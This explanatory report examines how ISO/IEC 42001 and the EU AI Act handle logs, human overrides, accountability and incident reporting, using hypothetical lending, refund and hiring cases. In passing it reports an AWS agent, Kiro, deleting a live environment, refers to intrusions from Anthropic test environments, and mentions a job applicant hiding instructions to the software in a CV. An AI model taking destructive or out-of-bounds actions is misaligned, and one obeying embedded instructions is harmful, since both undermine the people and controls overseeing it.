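The risk assessment must cover harm to individuals and society as well as to the lender. A lender that counted only its own losses would give a low rating to the risk of wrongly rejecting an applicant, because such a mistake costs it little. Designated managers must then approve the risk treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. If something goes wrong later, an investigator can ask them why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

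Suppose the internal auditor finds that an engineer changed the income figure without the owner's approval. This is a nonconformity, because the lender required that approval. Under clause 10.2 the lender must restore the old figure and deal with the consequences, which here would mean re-examining the rejected applications. It must also work out why the engineer skipped the approval, look for the same problem in other models, and check later that its remedy worked.

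Certification does not depend on the model being right, so a wrong rejection is not in itself a nonconformity. If the lender assessed the risk, applied its controls and accepted that the model would still reject some good applicants, those rejections are within its plan. An auditor can still criticise the reasoning behind the plan.

The standard also sets few deadlines. Internal audits, management reviews and risk assessments happen at "planned intervals", which the organisation chooses. The organisation must also repeat the risk assessment when someone proposes a significant change or one occurs, but the standard doesn't define "significant". Unless the lender decides in advance that a new way of calculating income is significant, its engineer could reasonably treat the change as routine.

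### Logs

Control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to decide at which stages an AI system should record events. At a minimum, the system should record them while it is in use. The organisation chooses which events to record and how long to keep them, within its own retention policy and the law.

The guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. It doesn't mention recording who approved a change or who overrode an output. The guidance on technical documentation covers changes to a running system. At the lender, the 3 March entry explaining the wrong rejection could therefore end up in a different file from the rejection. Ojewale and colleagues proposed recording human and technical events in a single sequence to avoid this problem.

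Clause 7.5.3 requires an organisation to protect the documents and records of its management system from improper use and loss of integrity. The organisation can choose the method, such as a hash chain or restricted access.

No control deals specifically with reading the log. Under the guidance on technical documentation, operating procedures can cover how staff prioritise and review event logs, but they don't have to. Control A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define how it will run the system, which should include monitoring its performance. A company could monitor performance with customer surveys or weekly tests, without ever opening the log.

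Two requirements in the main clauses go further, and an organisation cannot exclude them. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how to monitor it, and when to analyse the results. Clause 8.1 requires it to monitor whether its controls are effective and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. If an organisation relies on its logs to detect errors, these clauses effectively require someone or something to read the logs.

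### Overrides

Annex A has no control for human oversight. The word "override" appears only twice in the standard, both times in Annex B. The guidance on responsible use (B.9.3) lists reviewers with the authority to override the system's decisions as an example of oversight. The guidance on information for users (B.8.2) suggests telling users how and when to override the system.

Annex B refers more often to oversight in a broader sense. For instance, organisations should consider oversight when they design a system, and should train the people who carry it out. An organisation could still decide that a system needs no human review, give its reasons, and obtain a certificate.

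Overrides can nonetheless become compulsory in several ways:

- The organisation's own risk assessment may show that it needs them, in which case it must list them in its statement of applicability and make them work.
- If it adopts control A.9.4, it must use the system as the accompanying documentation describes, and the provider's instructions may require human review.
- A law or contract may require human review, and the organisation's AI policy must include a commitment to meet such requirements.

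The standard's guidance covers reviewers' authority and training but not their workload, the time they have for each case or the penalties for disagreeing with the system, all of which affect whether they can use an override in practice. An auditor who followed the guidance closely could confirm that trained staff at a company like naviHealth had the authority to extend a patient's stay without asking whether they risked dismissal for doing so.

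The closest protection is control A.3.3, which requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system. According to the guidance, this process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, give qualified staff the power to investigate, and protect people from reprisals. A care coordinator could use it to report the 1% target, but it would not protect a coordinator who kept extending stays without reporting the target.

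### Owners

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. The only two responsibilities it specifies are making sure the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on its performance. One compliance manager could do both for a company with 50 AI systems without the authority to switch any of them off.

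Control A.3.2 also requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. The guidance suggests areas that may need a role, such as safety, human oversight and supplier relationships. It also suggests documenting who runs a system and who is accountable for its use, particularly when it fails. But the organisation decides whether each system has its own owner. The 2011 guidance for American banks was stricter because it expected each model to have an owner with ultimate accountability.

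Three controls deal with what happens after an incident. The organisation must give outsiders a way to report harm (A.8.3), have a plan for telling users about incidents (A.8.4), and determine what it must report to others, such as regulators (A.8.5). The guidance recommends knowing the reporting deadlines, which authorities to notify and what details they need. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, which may have been enough for A.8.4 alone. But clause 8.1 also requires evidence that such controls work, so an auditor could have asked for the results of a drill.

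Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its customers and other parties, but doesn't prescribe who does what. For Anthropic and Irregular, the division could have specified who had to check that the test environments were cut off from the internet. Even if an organisation excludes A.10.2, clause 8.1 still requires it to control outside services that matter to the management system.

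The guidance recommends requiring suppliers to correct systems that perform badly or cause harm. A large bank may be able to insist on this, but a small company that buys the same service on standard terms may only be able to stop using it. When the organisation is itself the supplier, the guidance says it should tell customers the limits within which its system is valid.

### How TVS Supply Chain Solutions began

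*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how TVS, a logistics company in Britain that employs some of the researchers, started to apply the standard. TVS had built Sidekick, an assistant that answers employees' questions using company documents and code. The company already had management systems for information security, quality, and health and safety, among other things, so it compared their requirements with those of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO uses the same clause structure for all its management-system standards, which makes the comparison easier.

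The company found that AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement needed the most work. It did not mark roles and responsibilities as a priority, perhaps because its existing management systems covered them. To keep its risk assessments current, the AI team began collecting research papers in a database that staff can search using Sidekick.

TVS first monitored Sidekick by measuring the number of messages and users, the average response time and the number of messages per session. These figures show whether people use Sidekick, but not whether its answers are correct. The company treated them as a starting point and planned to add measures of performance and safety, for example through a channel for reporting incidents. An auditor might accept the usage figures as part of the evidence for clause 9.1, which lets an organisation choose what to measure. But clause 8.1 requires evidence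 that TVS's controls against wrong answers worked, which the usage figures would not provide.

In interviews with 24 members of the IT department, 13 said Sidekick did not give enough technical detail, which a count of messages could not have shown. Sidekick saves each question and answer, so a reviewer could also compare a random sample of answers with the documents they came from.

### How certification works

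ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify anyone. An organisation hires a certification body, usually a company, which audits it and decides whether to issue a certificate. IEC (2025) classes this as a third-party assessment. In most countries, a national accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. An organisation can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, so a customer should check whether the issuer is accredited.

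Certification bodies follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says specific competence criteria are needed partly because the market is new. Someone who has audited factories for 20 years may not be able to tell whether a company's tests would detect a decline in a model's accuracy. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, before ISO published these requirements.

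The first audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents to judge whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and examines records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. These yearly audits cover only part of the management system, and a fuller audit takes place before renewal.

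Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, it can accept a correction plan.

Auditors examine samples because they can't read everything. Suppose a company's procedure requires a log review every week, and an auditor asks for the records of six randomly chosen weeks in the past year. If staff reviewed the logs only in the 12 weeks before the audit, the chance that all six weeks fall in that period is about 1 in 22,000. If staff instead missed five scattered weeks, the sample has a 53% chance of including none of them.

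Even a small sample is therefore likely to expose a routine that began just before the audit, but it can easily miss occasional lapses. The check also depends on the auditor choosing the weeks, because a company that chooses them itself can produce six good records in both cases.

### A company that keeps logs nobody reads

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer questions about refunds. The shop has adopted the logging control and stores every conversation. The auditor discovers that nobody has opened the log in a year, during which the assistant promised some customers refunds they were not entitled to. The auditor's conclusion depends on what else the shop has documented and done.

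| What the auditor finds | Nonconformity? |
|---|---|
| A procedure requires a weekly log review, but nobody has done one | Yes, under clause 8.1: the shop did not follow its own process |
| The shop relies on the log to detect wrong promises but has assigned nobody to read it | Yes, under clauses 8.1 and 8.3: it has not checked whether this control works |
| The log is only for investigating complaints; staff test the assistant weekly and analyse refund disputes | Probably not |
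| The shop has not decided what to monitor or when | Yes, under clause 9.1 |
| An internal audit reported the unread log as a nonconformity in June, but nobody acted | Yes, under clause 10.2 |

None of these cases is a nonconformity under the logging control, A.6.2.8, because the assistant records events while it is in use. The third case is also reasonable, because a log that nobody reads routinely can still help to reconstruct an incident if the shop has another way to find out that one has happened.

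If the shop missed one weekly review, the auditor would probably call the nonconformity minor. The auditor would have good reason to call it major if the shop missed every review and had no other way to detect wrong promises.

In the first case, the shop broke its own rule. A competitor that never committed to reviewing its logs could avoid that finding, which gives companies a reason to commit to little. The shop could respond by deleting the weekly review from its procedure. An auditor who only compared the new procedure with the shop's practice would find that they matched. A careful auditor would ask how the shop now detects wrong promises. If the shop has no answer, it has moved from the first case to the second or the fourth.

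A company can also follow a procedure that fails to detect problems. A company that promises to review 1% of its test transcripts and does so has followed its procedure, even if that sample has little chance of catching intrusions as rare as those at Anthropic. To challenge this, an auditor would have to ask why the company thought 1% was enough.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is evidence that an organisation had a working management system when an outside auditor visited. The auditor looked at a sample of records and found that managers had assessed risks, chosen controls, audited their own work and corrected problems. A policy alone would not have been enough, because the standard requires evidence that people carried it out.

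The organisation defines the scope of the certificate. A company might certify the division that sells an AI product and leave out the one that uses AI to screen job applicants. A customer should therefore check the scope and ask for the statement of applicability. The organisation may decline to share the details, because clause 6.1.3 requires it to make its chosen controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

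A certificate does not prove that a particular AI system is safe. Surve and colleagues point out that an audit against the standard does not test the technical safety or security of the systems it covers. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Determining whether certified organisations have fewer failures requires data on failures.

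### Should the standard set a performance level?

The standard applies to organisations of any size or type that provide or use AI. Its defenders can argue that no single performance level would suit them all, because an error rate that is tolerable for an assistant that searches company documents could be disastrous for a system that reads cancer scans. A fixed figure could also become outdated as models improve, which a requirement to set, measure and review targets would avoid.

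Critics can reply that an organisation can pass by aiming low. The guidance uses the F1 score as an example of a target. This score combines precision *P*, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of real cases that it finds:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose two companies use AI to detect fraud.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 90% |
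| Recall | 50% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Company's own target | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Target met? | Yes | No |

The second company's system is better on both measures, yet only the second company has missed its target and must consider corrective action. The first company's system misses half of all fraud. An auditor can ask how the first company chose 0.60, since the guidance recommends considering expert advice and how well existing methods perform without AI. But the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use instead.

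The defence is convincing about error rates but less so about the gaps in logging, oversight and ownership, which could be filled without a common number. A standard for every kind of organisation could still require, for each AI system, a person with the power to stop it, a decision about who reads its log, and a written reason if nobody can override it. A small company could meet these requirements with a one-page document, and auditors would have something to check even at organisations that have promised very little.

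### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, offers no certification. It groups desired outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and is more explicit about oversight than ISO/IEC 42001. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and separate people's roles in overseeing AI systems, and Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its oversight processes. Measure 3.3 covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. A NIST table matches these outcomes to ISO/IEC 42001, but it uses the final draft of the standard and contains errors, such as labelling the guidance on roles "Management review inputs". An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification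 can add Map 3.5 to its statement of applicability as a control of its own, and an auditor can then check whether it has put that control into practice.

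## The EU AI Act: required logs, human oversight and incident reports

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is law. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

Suppose a software company starts selling a tool in January 2028 that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A retailer uses it to fill 20 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. A recruiter reads the 100 with the highest scores. On 3 May the software company releases a faulty update that makes the tool ignore any job that ended before 2005. Older applicants now appear to have less experience than they have, and their scores fall. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

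### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess the systems.

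According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that went on sale before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The law firm Cooley says the exemption covers a type and model, so a company can keep selling an unchanged design. A provider that launched its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to new customers for years without meeting the logging or oversight rules, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

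These dates have not changed again. In late November 2026, the *Article 17* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act still showed the consolidated text of 27 July.

### What the tool must record

Article 12, in the European Commission's edition, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that are relevant for three purposes:

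- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events to log to serve the three purposes.

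If the log holds only names and scores, an investigator can see that older applicants did worse after 3 May but not why. To find the fault, they would also need the software version and the work history that the tool extracted from each CV.

The recruiter's decisions may also be missing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is sound advice but a less certain reading of the law, since the Act expressly requires the reviewer's identity only for biometric systems. A provider could still log overrides on the ground that the deployer needs them to monitor the tool.

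### Who keeps the logs, and who reads them

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers the provider's duty, and Article 26 in the European Commission's edition covers the deployer's. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

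Six months may be too short a time to keep hiring logs. Suppose the tool gives a 57-year-old applicant a low score on 8 May, and she complains on 20 November after hearing that the retailer hired several younger people with less experience. A retailer that deletes its logs after six months would have deleted her entry on 8 November. It could hardly argue that six months suited the tool's purpose if applicants have longer to bring a discrimination claim.

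The phrase "under their control" can also leave the logs split between two companies. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the scores while the retailer's recruitment software holds the recruiter's decisions. Each company can then meet its own duty without anyone having a complete record, so the contract should give the retailer access to the provider's logs.

The Act requires both companies to monitor the tool, in different ways, but no article requires anyone to read the logs. The provider needs a post-market monitoring system, which the Act defines as activities to "collect and review experience" from the tool's use, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The retailer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions call for a monthly comparison of scores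 by age group, the retailer must carry it out and will probably need the logs to do so. If they recommend only that staff report anything unusual, the retailer could comply without opening the logs.

The provider therefore strongly influences how closely its customers watch its product. It also has a commercial reason to require little monitoring in its instructions, because a tool that needs monthly statistical checks is harder to sell. But undemanding instructions leave the provider with less information for its own monitoring, and a regulator could ask how it expected to discover a fault like the one in May.

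Banks are a partial exception. A bank that uses a high-risk system meets the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, and it keeps the logs as part of the records those rules require.

### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to do what the left-hand column describes, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

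| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | She knows which parts of a CV the tool reads, and can see that average scores fell after 3 May |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which the tool was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 40 out of 100 is a ranking score, not a 40% chance of doing the job well |
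| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | She can shortlist someone with a low score or read the applications without scores |
| Stop the system safely | She can halt the screening without losing any applications |

Deployers of remote biometric identification systems, unlike deployers of hiring tools, must have two competent people separately confirm a match before acting on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

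Article 26 requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The duty to suspend use goes further than a right to override, because the retailer cannot keep using the tool and rely on its recruiter to catch the errors.

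Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, which gives a job applicant whose CV was scored by software, for example, a reason to ask about it.

### Can Article 14 secure effective oversight?

The first objection is that the Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider and the retailer. Article 14 binds the provider, who cannot control how many applications the retailer gives each recruiter. Article 26 binds the retailer but leaves it free to decide how to resource the provider's oversight measures. A recruiter who must deal with 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she may have every ability listed in the table but no time to use them.

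People can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. A provider could warn about the bias in the manual and on the screen, and recruiters might still follow the scores. Those who do override them may make matters worse, as many participants did in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

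Defenders of the Act can point to the word "effectively", which means an override button alone is not enough. The oversight measures must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a regulator could object to a design in which recruiters consistently miss serious errors. Article 14 also treats oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the provider can't use the recruiter as an excuse for a tool that misreads CVs. This partly answers Green's concern that a right to override makes flawed tools seem acceptable.

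The word "authority" in Article 26 may also help. An employer that punished recruiters for departing from the scores, as former naviHealth staff say happened there, would struggle to show that the recruiters had authority to overrule the tool. But neither article mentions targets, discipline or caseloads, and regulators and courts will have to decide how much "authority" and "support" cover.

The recruiter in the hiring example has the right to reverse applicants' scores, but she reads only the 100 applications with the highest scores, and most of the people harmed by the update are among the other 1,900. Giving her more authority would not solve this problem. Reading all 1,900 at three minutes each would take 95 hours. A random sample of 60 would take three hours and, if the fault had wrongly excluded 95 of the 1,900, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Someone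 comparing the sampled CVs with the work histories in the log could then notice the missing jobs.

Article 14 can ensure that people have the means to override a system, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each organisation's own assessment. It cannot by itself ensure that they have good judgement or enough time. Much will depend on the evidence that regulators ask for. If they accept a manual and a training certificate, a retailer using a hiring tool could satisfy them even if its recruiters caught none of the tool's errors. Regulators would learn more by asking how many of the tool's known errors the recruiters had caught, and which applications they had been shown.

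The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, as the 2011 guidance for American banks did. IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, that person's decision-making authority, the events that should make them intervene, and the route for escalating a problem.

### Who answers at the provider and the deployer

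Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a documented quality management system. It must cover, among other things, testing, data management, changes to the AI system, post-market monitoring and incident reports. It must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every item the article lists.

At the software company, the framework should therefore show who had to check the 3 May update, who reviews customer reports, and who contacts the authorities. The Act doesn't require one person to answer for the whole tool. A company could give each of six managers a clear task and still have nobody who can withdraw the product unless the other five agree.

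The implementation must be proportionate to the provider's size but must still provide the protection the Act requires. The 2026 amendment extended this flexibility from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones that have fewer than 750 employees and stay within limits on turnover or assets.

Article 17 does not apply to the retailer. The retailer must assign people to oversee the tool, but it doesn't have to name an executive who answers for the decision to use it. A recruiter could then be the only person at the retailer named in connection with the tool, and could end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

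### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The fundamental rights category matters most for hiring tools. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so the faulty update could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

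Under Article 73, in the European Commission's edition, the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and within these limits:

| Type of incident | Latest report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
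| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suppose the retailer discovers the age discrimination on 12 June and tells the software company the same day. The software company must report it no later than 27 June. If the tool has discriminated in several EU countries, the incident might count as a widespread infringement, and the company would have only until 14 June. Under the Commission's draft guidance, providers should use the deployer's business address if an incident's exact location is unknown, according to the law firm Freshfields.

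The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. This suits a case like Cruise's, where a company knows what happened before it knows why, but it works only if someone is responsible for the second report. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The software company should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version before it repairs the tool. The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report, and its measures may include a product recall, as Latham & Watkins point out.

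All these deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so reporting depends on how well companies monitor their systems. If neither the provider nor the deployer compares scores by age, they may never become aware of the discrimination and would then have nothing to report.

The amended timetable on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 73. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2026. It will probably have little effect on hiring tools before December 2027, because the rules that make them high-risk do not apply until then.

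### Incidents and audits under three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the large developers of the most capable AI models, so a retailer does not come under their laws merely by using a hiring tool. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A reporting deadline does not ensure that a developer looks for incidents, but outside auditors could check whether it does.

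### The supporting standards

The articles leave open many details that European standards are supposed to supply. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. When the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the law firm CMS, the standard's Annex ZA shows which requirements those are.

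| Standard | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Provider's quality management system | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 | Yes, for the parts of Article 17 it covers |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | 2026 edition; European version at final draft | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |
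| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | AI management system | Published | No |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records the standard's adoption in July and its citation three months later. According to the German engineering association VDE, an earlier draft made top management responsible and required defined roles throughout the organisation.

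Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the international standard under its 2026 number in *Artificial intelligence*, but still shows the European version as a final draft.

The draft of the international standard in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings. Applied to the hiring tool, they might look like this:

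| Source of the event | Examples in the draft | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | The tool cannot read a CV, or an applicant hides instructions to the software in one |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended range, model drift | Scores for applicants over 50 fall sharply after 3 May |
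| Human oversight | Actions by the people who supervise the system | The recruiter shortlists someone with a low score |

The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event, so it would fill part of the gap in Article 12. It also requires the technical documentation, where applicable, to recommend how often and how widely to monitor relevant events. If the provider repeats that recommendation in its instructions for use, Article 26 requires the retailer to follow it. The standard and the instructions could therefore create a duty to read the log, although the Act contains no such rule.

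The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, follows the Act more closely. It covers events that help people analyse risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, that may indicate a substantial modification, or that support monitoring by the provider or deployer. Providers would have to keep reassessing which events to log. That would have been useful at the software company, which might not have thought to log extracted work histories until after the fault.

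Work on standards for human oversight is less advanced. The Commission asked for them too, but the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* mentions human oversight among the topics EN 18286 covers. But EN 18286 is a quality management standard, which can require a provider to have a procedure for designing oversight but does not set how many errors a recruiter should catch. Until a cited standard covers Article 14, providers must choose their own method and document it.

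### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The "EN" in EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 shows that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, but adoption is separate from citation in the Official Journal. Only cited standards give a presumption of conformity, according to Intertek Inform's *Information technology* (2026), a sales page for the Irish edition.

The content of ISO/IEC 42001 would also fall short. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) calls the standard a foundation for the risk and quality management that the Act requires, but finds that it does not cover every EU requirement. The standard lets an organisation exclude controls, whereas a provider that considers its hiring tool safe must still include post-market monitoring in its Article 17 quality management system.

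A certificate also does not show that the tool can record events, because the audit covers the organisation, not the product. EN 18286 has the same limit. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but must show separately that the tool keeps adequate logs and that a recruiter can overrule it.

The software company could still reuse much of its work for ISO/IEC 42001, such as its risk assessments, internal audits and records of corrected faults. Before it buys the tool, the retailer should ask for the certificate and also find out which events the tool logs, how long the provider keeps the logs, and what the instructions will require the retailer's own staff to check.

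## Do certified or better-governed organisations fail less often?

A retailer that picks a hiring tool because its provider holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate assumes that certified companies make fewer serious mistakes. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing AI incidents at certified organisations with those at similar uncertified ones. The best evidence comes from older management standards and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

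### How many organisations hold a certificate

The ISO Survey, a yearly count of certificates to ISO's management standards, did not include ISO/IEC 42001 until its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). Other estimates come from companies that have something to sell and benefit if the certificate looks rare. ISMS.online, a compliance-software company, estimated in early 2026 that fewer than 500 organisations worldwide were certified. In October the Malaysian technology company Aventra said it was one of fewer than 400, in a press release carried as LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026).

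The older standards are far more common. The survey counted 1,611,729 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001) and 739,390 for environmental management (ISO 14001) at the end of 2025. A year earlier there were 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001), according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Changes from year to year are hard to interpret, because important certification bodies sometimes don't take part, as the consultancy Mesopartner points out.

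The few certificate holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. Two of them appear earlier as examples of failure. In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, and a month later its agent Kiro deleted a live environment. But the certificate AWS had announced in 2024 covered four named services, which did not include Kiro or the cost-tracking service it disrupted.

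The failures at AWS and Anthropic are poor evidence against certification. Both companies use far more AI than most, so they have more opportunities to fail, and nobody knows how many failures they would have had without a certificate.

Aventra told clients in a press release that its certificate let them skip months of supplier checks. Clients who skipped them would be relying on a benefit that nobody has measured.

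### What surveys of AI governance measure

BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) brings together several surveys of how companies govern AI. BSI sells training and certification for ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Survey | Participants | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Company Data Initiative | 3,000 companies | 40% have board or committee oversight of AI; 12% have policies on human oversight |
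| Foundry | 662 IT leaders and 249 business users | 53% have a formal approval process; 83% have or plan an AI steering committee |
| BSI | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries | 24% have an AI governance programme; 35% formally assess how their AI systems perform |

These figures describe what companies have set up or plan to set up, not how often their systems fail. They also depend on the question asked. The 83% includes companies that only plan a committee, and a company can have a committee without a policy on who may override a system.

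BSI itself found "little evidence" that any one way of organising AI governance is best at preventing failures. It cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which senior leaders' oversight was associated with higher profits from AI. But profit is a poor measure of how often systems fail, because an insurer or lender can make money from a system that wrongly turns people away.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) polled business leaders, who may not know whether their staff follow a procedure. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled people closer to the work, in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. They reported gaps in policy, training and incident readiness, but they too were describing their own organisations.

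IBM pays for its yearly study of data breaches, and the Ponemon Institute, a research company, collects the data. The 2025 edition covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. In 13% of them the breach involved an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems.

IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls is evidence that the controls prevent breaches only if organisations without an AI breach lack them less often. IBM did not study organisations that had avoided a breach altogether. The sample is also small, since the 13% of organisations that reported an AI breach amounts to only about 78.

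Academic research has not answered the question. In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues concluded that researchers had argued for most of the proposed controls without measuring their effects, and that the field had no shared measures of accountability. In a master's dissertation, *Bridging the Gap*, Lee (2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI governance and concluded that its effectiveness depends on context. That is plausible, but a company can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect with or without a given control.

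### How a useless programme can appear to work

Even a survey that counted failures could mislead, because companies with AI governance programmes differ from other companies in many ways. BSI reports that 34% of large enterprises have a programme, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. The share is 28% among organisations more than ten years old and 11% among those less than five years old.

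Suppose a country has 10,000 large companies and 10,000 small ones, and programmes are as common among them as in BSI's figures. Each year 2% of the large companies and 6% of the small ones have a serious AI failure, and the programmes make no difference.

| | With a programme | Without a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 3,400, with 68 failures | 6,600, with 132 failures |
| Small companies | 1,600, with 96 failures | 8,400, with 504 failures |
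| All companies | 5,000, with 164 failures | 15,000, with 636 failures |
| Failure rate | 3.3% | 4.2% |

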